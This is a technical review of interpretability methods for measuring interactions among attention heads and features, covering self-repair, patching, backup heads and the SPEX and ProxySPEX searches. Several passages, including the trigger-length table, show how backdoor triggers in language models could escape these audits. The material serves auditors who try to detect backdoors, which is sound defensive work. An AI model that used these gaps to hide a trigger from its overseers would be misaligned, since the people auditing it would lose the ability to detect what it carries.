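Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derived how a head's output responds to a small change in what it reads at one earlier token $j$. If $x_j$ is the normalised vector at that token, $v_j$ its value vector, and $\bar v$ the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors, then

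$$\frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial x_j} = A_j W_V + A_j\,(v_j - \bar v)\,\frac{q^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}$$

The first part is the change in what the head copies. The second part is the change in where the head attends, and contains the product of the query, key and value. This second part is zero when $v_j = \bar v$, because moving attention towards a token has no effect if the token's value matches what the head already receives.

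Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how this can hide an important token. Suppose three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating either of the first two tokens' scores moves that token's attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both moves the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report it in all the models and inputs they tested. If a prompt contained a backdoor's trigger twice, an auditor who ablated one copy at a time could conclude that neither mattered.

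Gradients fail here for the same reason. Let $g_j$ be how much the output would gain from more attention on token $j$, and $\bar g$ the attention-weighted average of these gains. The gradient of the output with respect to the score of token $j$ is

$$A_j\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

which is zero if all the attended tokens offer the same gain. The method that Edin and colleagues propose flattens the softmax while it computes gradients, so that tokens with little attention, which probably carry different information, count for more. They chose this by trial and error, as the technique that best imitated ablating several scores together. It gives better rankings of components on a standard benchmark for circuit searches, but it doesn't tell an auditor which tokens were substituting for each other.

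They also correct the double counting that arises when one activation feeds both the query and the key. If the activation is 3 and the weights turn it into a query of 12 and a key of 15, the score is 180, so removing the activation lowers it by 180. The gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the joint effect once for the query and once for the key.

### What patching a head measures

To test whether a head matters for a behaviour, researchers usually run the model on a prompt $a$ that produces the behaviour and on a comparison prompt $a'$ that doesn't, then move the head's activation from one run to the other. Noising puts the activation from $a'$ into the run on $a$ and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Denoising puts the activation from $a$ into the run on $a'$ and measures how much of the behaviour appears. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse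 of Multiple Mediators* that the two measurements differ by an interaction.

Let $Y(a)$ be the output on prompt $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output on $a$ when head $M$ has its activation from $a'$. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

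$$\text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a') = \text{INT}$$

This is the four-term interaction between the head's own activation and everything that bypasses the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the mediated interaction. Every head has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past it and the other heads in its layer work alongside it. (The terms have a confusing history: Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity that is here the pure effect.)

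Suppose a backdoor needs one head to detect the trigger and another to detect the request, and the harmful output is 1 when both do and 0 otherwise. Denoising either head alone has no effect, because the other detection is still missing, while noising either head lowers the output by 1. If instead each head can produce the output alone, denoising either head raises the output by 1 and noising either has no effect. An auditor who used only one of the two methods would miss one of these backdoors.

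Measuring the pure effect, the natural indirect effect and the interaction for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes only 290 runs per pair of prompts, because all heads share the runs on the two unmodified prompts.

The size of the interaction depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that the later layers compute from the residual stream. If $z'$ is the residual stream on the comparison prompt, the four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at $z'$, $z'+\delta_M$, $z'+\delta_B$ and $z'+\delta_M+\delta_B$. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

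$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ over the region between the four points. It follows that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The interaction is therefore small if the prompts are similar or the later layers are nearly linear between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by both effects and compared the rankings. On a test of subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task, it was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium,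 the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

Choosing very similar prompts makes the two methods agree, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. If the comparison prompt only swaps the names, both prompts repeat a name, so heads that detect the repetition change little. In that comparison, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked among the top 26 by noising, although one ranked second when the comparison prompt had three different names.

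Artificial test models can also make patching look more reliable than it is. Some benchmarks for circuit searches use transformers with known mechanisms, compiled from short programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no mediated interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a search method could score well on them without handling interactions.

### The heads that choose a name

The same researchers measured the effects of each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, using comparison prompts with three different names. Five heads show how much the two measures can differ. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. The values are changes in the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name.

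| Head | Role in the task | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover, copies the correct name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | steers the name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover, opposes the correct name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

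Noising ranks L9H9 only 12th of the 144 heads and L9H6 142nd, which would make L9H6 one of the heads most harmful to the task, even though it copies the correct name. Denoising ranks L8H6 133rd, although noising ranks it first. L8H6 has no role on the comparison prompt, where no name is repeated, so putting its activation there has no effect.

Single heads don't determine what happens when an auditor removes several. Let $Y(C)$ now be the output on the original prompt when all heads in the set $C$ have their activations from the comparison prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expand the total damage as

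$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

with

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

Apart from its sign, xINT is a Möbius coefficient calculated from the heads removed instead of the heads present, so the expansion is exact. For a single head, it equals the natural indirect effect. For a pair, it equals the damage from removing both heads minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, so its sign convention is the opposite of INT's.

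The published circuit for this task has 26 heads, which form 325 pairs and about 67 million sets of two or more. That is too many to measure, so search methods such as ProxySPEX sample combinations of heads. But an auditor can also treat a whole group of heads as one component. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

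The other 118 heads therefore help by 1.44 when the circuit is working and hurt by 1.08 when it is ablated. Ablating everything did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the harm. The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit, so it would measure only the 1.44 and wouldn't show that the same heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone.

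Pairs are easier to interpret. The circuit has four heads like L8H6 and nine that supply them with information about the repeated name. For all 36 pairs across the two groups, the joint damage was less than the sum of the separate damages, as expected if the heads work in series.

When ablating two heads together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, the heads may be redundant, but L8H6 and L10H7 are not. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and ablating L10H7 alone raises it by 1.25, so the effects should nearly cancel, but ablating both lowers it by about 0.60. L10H7 opposes the correct name less when L8H6 is missing, so removing it helps less.

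Similar effects occur outside attention. In a task that requires GPT-2 small to complete a year with a later one, ablating the second MLP alone reduced performance by 0.374 logits, and ablating the third alone reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions.

### Interactions across many layers

The curvature bound needs the second derivatives of everything the later layers compute, which are hard to obtain for a large model. Khemais tried to use the model's weights to bound the interaction between two ablations in different layers. That interaction is again exactly a double integral of a second derivative, here over the strengths of the two ablations, each from 0 to 1.

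Turning this into a bound requires a limit on how much each layer in between can amplify a change. Khemais derived such a limit for one attention head and one changed token, from the formula for $\partial \bar v/\partial x_j$ above:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial x_j}\right\| \le A_j\|W_V\| + A_j\,\|v_j-\bar v\|\,\frac{\|W_K\|\,\|q\|}{\sqrt d}$$

The bound held at all 12 places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it was 12 to 111 times larger than the measured response. A version that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times too large. Applying the bound across several layers would multiply these factors, and Khemais leaves open whether the result would still be useful. An auditor therefore has a guarantee for one step through one head, but not for the interaction between distant heads.

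Measurements suggest that such interactions are too large to ignore. In five small transformers, Khemais tested 18 ablations that each spanned two or more layers. The part of the interaction that arose between layers had a median size of 0.59 logits. The total interaction was about half as large, at 0.30, because interactions within layers often cancelled some of the part between layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais ablated a head and an MLP on each of three prompts. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size.

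### Finding backup heads

If a behaviour survives when a component is ablated, that is poor evidence that the component wasn't responsible, because backups may compensate, as they do for GPT-2 small's three name movers. Tests of single heads can miss these backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have identical values on any score that an auditor calculates for each head in the intact model.

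Their method, conditional co-ablation, requires the auditor to name a primary set of components, such as the three name movers. It then measures the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it. If $z$ denotes the model's logits and the subscript shows what is missing, the score for head $u$ and primary set $P$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P\cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

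where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a change in the logits: its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities of the intact model and averaged over prompts and positions. The score is high for a head that matters much more once the primary set is gone. Scoring a head takes two ablations, however many components are in the primary set.

The change in the head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. With three name movers in that set, these are three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The auditor gets the total without measuring each interaction separately, but can't tell from it which interactions were responsible.

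Gong and colleagues tested whether the score would rank the eight documented backups above the 133 other candidate heads. Its ROC-AUC was 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665, and the best score using only effects measured after removing the name movers reached 0.767, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

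They also tested whether the heads they found compensated for the removed name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads could not respond. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The top eight must therefore include heads outside the documented list that also compensate.

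The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the scores agreed with the measured compensation in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next strongest heads of the same type in only five. An auditor must also find the primary components of the behaviour before using the method.

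The documented list of backup heads is an uncertain standard. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three name movers with activations from the comparison prompts, three of the eight backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) had no more effect than before. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effect of L11H2 changed from 0.36 against the correct name to 0.24 in its favor. The type of ablation may explain part of the difference, since patching removes only what differs between two prompts, while zero ablation removes a head's entire output.

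### How much of this is repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most "backup" components are active all along, rather than switching on when another component fails, as the name suggests. In their account, a downstream component normally counteracts an upstream one, and ablating the upstream one leaves it less to counteract. They call such a downstream component a counterweight.

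To test this, they changed the upstream signal by degrees. They took pairs of true and false statements and found the one or two neurons that carried more than half of each model's verdict. They then set those neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. A switch would leave a downstream component's contribution flat until some threshold. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

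$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted most of the variation at intermediate doses. On the "Mary and John" task, the researchers varied the signal from the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

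L10H7, the negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for L11H2. Results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues are consistent with this. When they patched all three name movers, the effect of L10H7 went from −1.25 to +0.27, a shift of 1.52. The shifts of all eight documented backups add up to 1.06, and more than half of that comes from L11H2, which also opposes the correct name in the intact model. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit therefore comes from heads that normally oppose the correct name and stop doing so.

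This changes the explanation of the interactions, but they still exist. A component's contribution at dose +1 minus its contribution at dose −1 is $2\gamma$, which is an interaction between that component and the upstream signal. Ablating one head still understates its importance, and freezing the heads that respond still does damage, whether or not they were active beforehand.

Even a dormant backup head can follow the law. If its own contribution is 0.3 and its slope is −0.3, it contributes nothing at dose +1, 0.3 at dose 0 and 0.6 at dose −1. For this same head, Gong and colleagues would correctly find no effect in the intact model and a clear one after ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues would correctly find a straight line.

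If the law held widely, an auditor could estimate an interaction from small changes that keep the model close to normal operation. The evidence doesn't yet justify relying on the law. The 81 components came from a search for directions that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The extra doses all lay between the doses used to fit the line, and a curve through the same three points predicted the responses to them about six times better than the line did, measured by squared error relative to the noise. The response also levels off beyond dose −1.

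Ordinary ablation often produces a dose outside the range where the law applies. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one statement and 2 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5. On the "Mary and John" task, replacing L9H6's output with its average produced a dose outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs. The same intervention can therefore be moderate on one prompt and extreme on another, which may be one reason earlier studies found self-repair so erratic.

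Rescaling by the normalisation layers, another proposed source of self-repair, seems to explain little of it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling in the cases they checked. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their increase in effect.

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the slopes without running the model. A later head's slope tended to be steeper the more closely the name movers' output matched the directions that the head's query weights read (rank correlation 0.82). The key and value weights showed no such relation. Ten heads are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the later heads respond to the name movers mainly by changing where they attend. If so, QK terms should show the response, provided the auditor recalculates them after the ablation.

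## Searching for higher-order interactions without listing them all

A prompt with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. In general, $n$ features form roughly $n^d/d!$ sets of size $d$. An auditor can usually test every pair, sometimes every triple, and almost never every larger set.

Running the model on every combination of components is feasible only when there are a handful of components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* does this for ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, which took 1,024 combinations. Having every output made it possible to report each pair's largest interaction across all combinations of the other eight heads, instead of an average in which effects with opposite signs could cancel. Twenty heads would need about a million combinations, and 96 heads would need about 8 × 10^28.

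A faster search has to make assumptions about the interactions, usually sparsity (only a few sets have large interactions), low order (those sets are small) and hierarchy (a large interaction comes with large interactions among subsets of the same features). SPEX relies on sparsity and low order, and ProxySPEX adds hierarchy. Both look for large Fourier coefficients, which are less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients.

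### SPEX

Kang and colleagues treat the search as a decoding problem. A receiver can recover a message from a noisy signal if the sender encoded it suitably. In SPEX, the message is which features belong to an important set, and the encoding is the choice of features to mask in each run.

The method gives every feature a random label of $b$ bits, with $b = 8$ in the experiments, and makes one mask for each of the 256 possible 8-bit strings. A mask keeps a feature if the feature's label and the mask's string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. SPEX runs the model on these masks and computes the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. Each of the resulting numbers is a sum of many of the coefficients the auditor wants:

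$$U(j) = \sum_{T:\ \text{label}(T)=j} F(T)$$

The label of a set $T$ is the XOR of its features' labels, and SPEX adds together the coefficients of sets that share a label. Engineers call this aliasing and usually try to avoid it. SPEX causes it deliberately because, if few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. With 50 large coefficients, each has an 83% chance of being the only large one in its sum.

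Such a sum gives the coefficient's approximate size but not the set it belongs to. To find the set, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with some features flipped, so each mask now keeps the flipped features it removed before and removes those it kept. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of flipped features.

Suppose there are seven features, numbered in binary from 001 to 111. SPEX could flip all the features with a 1 in the last place, then those with a 1 in the middle, then those with a 1 in the first place. If the sign reverses only for the first and last places, the set could contain only feature 5 (101). Three flips can identify any single feature, but features 1 and 4 together would cause the same reversals as feature 5, so larger sets need more flips.

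SPEX takes its flips from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. About $t\log_2 n$ flips can identify any set of up to $t$ features, or about 50 flips for 1,000 features when $t = 5$. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder still finds the right set as long as the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. With $t = 5$, it can find a set of three despite two wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right.

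When two large coefficients land in the same sum, SPEX may be unable to decode either. It uses three independent labellings because coefficients that share a sum under one will probably be separate under another. Whenever SPEX decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sum containing it under each labelling. This may leave another coefficient alone in its sum, so the process, known as message passing, continues until SPEX can decode nothing more.

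With $C$ labellings, the total cost is about

$$C \times 2^b \times t\log_2 n$$

runs of the model. For 1,000 features this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 10, or about 38,000 runs, and doubling the number of features adds only about 3,800 more. But the method needs sparsity. If 1,000 coefficients were large, only about 6% would be alone in a sum under at least one labelling, and there would be little to subtract.

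Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on questions about long passages, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words. It predicted the model's output under random masking up to about 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. One question came with 128 sentences of context, which form 341,376 possible triples. The largest third-order interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

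The researchers also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model read a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Scores for individual words had linked "trolley" to the error but didn't show the combination. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

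These search methods are unnecessary for a few dozen features. Thirty features form only 4,525 combinations of up to three, so an auditor can fit all their coefficients at once with LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Kang and colleagues recommend this when the number of features and the maximum order are both small.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so Butler and colleagues looked for more structure to exploit. They ran SPEX on examples of sentiment analysis and image captioning until its predictions were accurate, and took the sets of features with the largest Fourier coefficients. For each set, they checked how many of the subsets with one feature fewer also had one of the largest coefficients. For a triple ABC, these subsets are AB, AC and BC. More than 80% of such subsets did, however many coefficients the researchers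 counted as largest.

Hierarchy in this sense doesn't require any pair to have an effect on its own. The three-part AND is perfectly hierarchical, because all eight of its Fourier coefficients are equally large.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks that each keep about half of the features. It then fits gradient-boosted trees that predict the model's output from the mask. Each tree splits the masks by whether one feature is present, then splits each group again by another feature. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fitting algorithm chooses each split by how much it improves the predictions, so a tree can find a three-feature interaction one feature at a time, as long as each feature improves the predictions once the tree has split on the previous ones.

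The next step is to read the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which requires no more runs. Starting from the ends of the branches, the algorithm combines the coefficients of the two sides of each split. For a split on feature $i$ and any set $S$ of features below it,

$$F(S) = \frac{F_{\text{absent}}(S) + F_{\text{present}}(S)}{2}, \qquad F(S\cup\{i\}) = \frac{F_{\text{absent}}(S) - F_{\text{present}}(S)}{2}$$

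Suppose a tree outputs 1 if A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. On the side where A is present, the split on B gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. On the side where A is absent, both values are 0. Combining the two sides gives a constant of 1/4 and coefficients of −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for the pair, which are the correct values for an AND.

Finally, ProxySPEX discards the small coefficients and can re-estimate the rest by regression. In Butler and colleagues' tests, about 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set. According to Thies and colleagues, ProxySPEX keeps the smallest set of coefficients that accounts for 95% of the sum of their squares. Their own method, ProxySHAP, does not apply this cut-off.

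ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Including the time to fit the trees, it was about three times faster on a small text model and five times faster on an image-and-text model. Across four datasets, it predicted outputs about 15–25% better than a LASSO regression on single features, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

The researchers also applied it to training data. They treated each of 50,000 training images as a feature and used 300,000 existing models, each trained on a random half of the images, as the runs. For individual test images, they found similar training images that were partly redundant, and images from different classes that together helped the model draw the right boundary between classes.

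### Groups of attention heads in Llama

The published experiment most relevant to attention used ProxySPEX on whole heads. Butler and colleagues took three groups of layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they removed 5,000 random subsets of heads, one at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Data collection took about two and a half hours per group on a single GPU.

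The researchers then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. For comparison, they also chose heads with LASSO and took the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. On 111 held-out questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in every group of layers and at every pruning level. Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. However, the way they rescaled the remaining heads may have inflated these same-layer interactions.

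The comparison shows that interactions between heads matter, but it does not show that interactions among three or more heads do. LASSO used only single heads, so ProxySPEX's advantage might come entirely from pairs. The 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, fewer than the number of runs, so a regression on all pairs would have been a feasible way to test this.

Accuracy on a set of questions is also a poor measure for finding rare behaviour, because an interaction that decides the answer to a single question changes accuracy by less than one percentage point. An auditor would do better to measure how strongly the model favours a harmful answer on one suspicious prompt.

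### When the assumptions fail

Parity functions violate hierarchy most clearly. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random sets of five features, each with a large coefficient for the whole set and none for its subsets. The trees predicted these functions poorly. Until a tree has split on four of the five features, the fifth makes no difference to the average output, so nothing guides the early splits. SPEX doesn't depend on such guidance. A parity of five features is a single large coefficient, and five is the largest interaction size SPEX can decode under its default settings.

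Whether the hierarchy exists can depend on the removal method. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* analyses a model that computes the parity of three features, replacing each removed feature with a random value and measuring the average squared error. The error is 0 if all three features are intact and 1/2 if any is missing, because the model is then right only half the time. This is an AND pattern, which trees can learn. However, each mask needs several runs to average over the random values.

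Attention can also produce three-way interactions without pairwise ones. Suppose three key-side features each add 10 to a token's attention score, which is otherwise 0, and the only other token has a score of 15. The first token gets almost no attention with one feature or none, and almost all of it with two or three. Its attention weight is therefore close to a majority vote, whose Fourier coefficients have size 1/4 for each single feature and for the triple, but 0 for every pair. A search that extended only large pairs would miss the triple. A tree could still find it, because each feature has an effect on its own, and the other two still matter after a split on the first.

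Long triggers cause a different problem, because random masks rarely leave them intact. If a mask keeps each feature with probability $p$, it keeps all $d$ parts of a trigger with probability $p^d$. The table shows how many of 5,000 masks would keep the whole trigger on average.

| Parts in the trigger | Keeping half of the features | Keeping 75% | Keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 | 2,109 | 3,645 |
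| 5 | 156 | 1,187 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 5 | 282 | 1,743 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 16 | 608 |

SPEX and ProxySPEX both use random masks that keep about half of the input's parts. With 5,000 such masks, a 20-part trigger would almost certainly never appear whole, and no analysis of the data could find it. A trigger that does appear may still be too rare to affect the fit. An ordinary feature that changes the output by 1 contributes 0.25 to the variance over these masks, while a ten-part trigger with the same effect contributes less than 0.001. If these were the only two effects, a model that left out the trigger would still explain 99.6% of the variance. The 95% cut-off in ProxySPEX could therefore discard the trigger even if the trees had learned it.

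Keeping more features per mask helps, and the trees can work with such masks, whereas SPEX requires masks that keep about half. But keeping more features also makes redundancy harder to detect. If any of three heads can produce a behaviour alone, the behaviour disappears only when all three are missing. This happens in about 625 of 5,000 masks that keep half of the heads, but in only about 5 of 5,000 that keep 90%. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of interaction to expect should use both kinds of mask.

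No mask of any kind can reveal a backdoor if the prompt lacks part of its trigger.

### Do networks use only a few interactions?

Sparsity matters most, because both methods depend on it. The main theoretical argument for it comes from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few large Möbius coefficients on an input if three conditions hold:

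- No interaction involves more than $M$ of the $n$ input variables.
- On average, the network becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
- Confidence doesn't fall too fast as more of the input is masked. With $m'$ variables visible instead of $m$, the average output, measured from the fully masked input, is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times as large.

Together these limit the sum of the interactions of each order, because the average outputs at different levels of masking determine those sums. If a sum is small, and its positive and negative interactions don't largely cancel, only a few interactions can be large. The limit on their number grows roughly as $n^p$, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

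Researchers tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each. Of the 1,024 possible interactions among these words, an average of 29 to 51 were at least 5% as large as the largest one, well below the theoretical limit of about 184 to 293. The models' confidence rose steadily with the number of visible words in 85–90% of sentences. The other sentences had more large interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

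The first condition excluded very little in this test, although it seems to assume much of the conclusion. The researchers set $M$ to 9, which ruled out only the interaction among all ten words. The more serious limitation is that the test used only ten words. The researchers measured $p$ at about 0.9 to 1.5. If the number of large interactions grew as fast as the theory allows, $p = 1.5$ would mean 1,000 times as many for 1,000 words as for ten. Thirty interactions would become 30,000, which is a tiny fraction of the possible sets but far too many for SPEX with its usual settings, or for a person to read.

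Newer models give similar results. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) examined image classifiers, a 3D-shape classifier and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine or ten parts of each input. They found an average of 10 to 79 large interactions, depending on the model, and the 100 largest predicted the output on all masks with an $R^2$ of 0.997. However, the small counts partly reflect the method. They allowed both AND and OR interactions, which gave them about twice as many terms as outputs to explain, and chose the solution with the smallest total size, which favours sparse explanations. A large error on the complete prompt is also possible even with a high $R^2$ over all masks, because the complete prompt is only one of the 1,024 cases.

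Their results on an image classifier suggest that higher-order interactions are often specific to the training data. They trained a second copy of the classifier on different images and checked which interactions both copies had. The two copies shared more than 70% of the total effect of single image regions, but only about 33% of the total effect of sixth-order interactions. A backdoor is also specific to one model's training, so an auditor with a comparable clean model could prioritize interactions that the clean model lacks.

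Other studies also report sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions in language models were close to zero. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX on protein models and found that relatively few coefficients, mostly of low order, predicted the results well. But it searched only up to order five, so it could not have found interactions above that order.

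The sparsity claim seems to have drawn little independent criticism, and the most useful objections come from its proponents. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports about 20 to 80 large interactions per input, but notes that no theory guarantees that a set with a large effect represents anything meaningful. Ren and colleagues also list exceptions where interactions are not sparse, including parity, periodic functions, random noise in the output and OR relationships among many variables. As an example of an OR relationship, a classifier might recognise the sky from any one of many blue patches, and they would treat the whole group of patches as a single concept.

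OR relationships may be common in attention circuits because of backup heads. An OR of ten heads has 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients, all of the same size. Allowing OR terms represents the same relationship with one coefficient, but the auditor then has to decide which kind of term describes the mechanism.

Sparsity in the Möbius basis also doesn't guarantee the Fourier sparsity that SPEX needs. Kang and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues' evidence of sparse Möbius coefficients to support Fourier sparsity, but an AND of $d$ features has one nonzero Möbius coefficient and $2^d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. Thirty interactions of order three produce at most 240 Fourier coefficients, while a single interaction of order ten produces 1,024. This evidence therefore supports SPEX only if the interactions are also of low order.

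### What a test on attention features would need

Researchers have tested SPEX and ProxySPEX on words, sentences, image patches, training examples and whole attention heads. No published study seems to have used either method on SAE features or QK terms, so their performance there is unknown.

The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who used 16 SAE features at a time and listed all 120 pairs. They fitted the pairs with 256 random masks per prompt and tested the predictions on another 128. When they replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, the predictions were worse for all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. However, a few of the 560 possible triples could still be important without affecting this comparison much.

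Higher-order interactions may matter more when researchers steer a model by adding features. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 difficult exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Some of that 39% is probably error in fitting the coefficients, but higher orders could still explain much more of the variation than in the experiments that only removed features. The 16 directions have 65,536 possible combinations, so running all of them might be feasible.

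*PolySAE* (2026) trains an SAE whose decoder includes products of two and three features. The interactions it learns help reconstruct an activation, so they don't show how features jointly affect attention or the model's answer, but they could supply candidate interactions to test.

The attention score doesn't need a search, because it has no interactions beyond the QK terms. A first test could instead use the attention weight. An auditor would take the 20 largest QK terms for one token, hold everything else fixed, and calculate the weight for all 1,048,576 combinations of those terms. This requires only the softmax formula, so it takes almost no compute and gives the exact answer. SPEX and ProxySPEX could then run on a small sample of the same combinations to see which interactions they recover.

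The next step would be to measure the model's output. With 100 active features on each side of one pair of tokens, there are 200 features to mask. At Butler and colleagues' sampling rates, ProxySPEX would need about 3,000 to 12,000 runs and SPEX about 29,000. Their Llama experiment took about 0.014 seconds per question, so 12,000 runs on a prompt of similar length would take about three minutes. The test should mask features only in the input to the heads' QK circuits, so that it doesn't also change what the heads copy and mix two mechanisms.

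Searching a whole prompt is harder because a thousand tokens with 100 active features each have 100,000 in total, far more than the 1,000 or so inputs on which Kang and colleagues demonstrated SPEX. The auditor would have to choose a few hundred features in advance, for example those with the largest QK terms, and the search could find only interactions among them.

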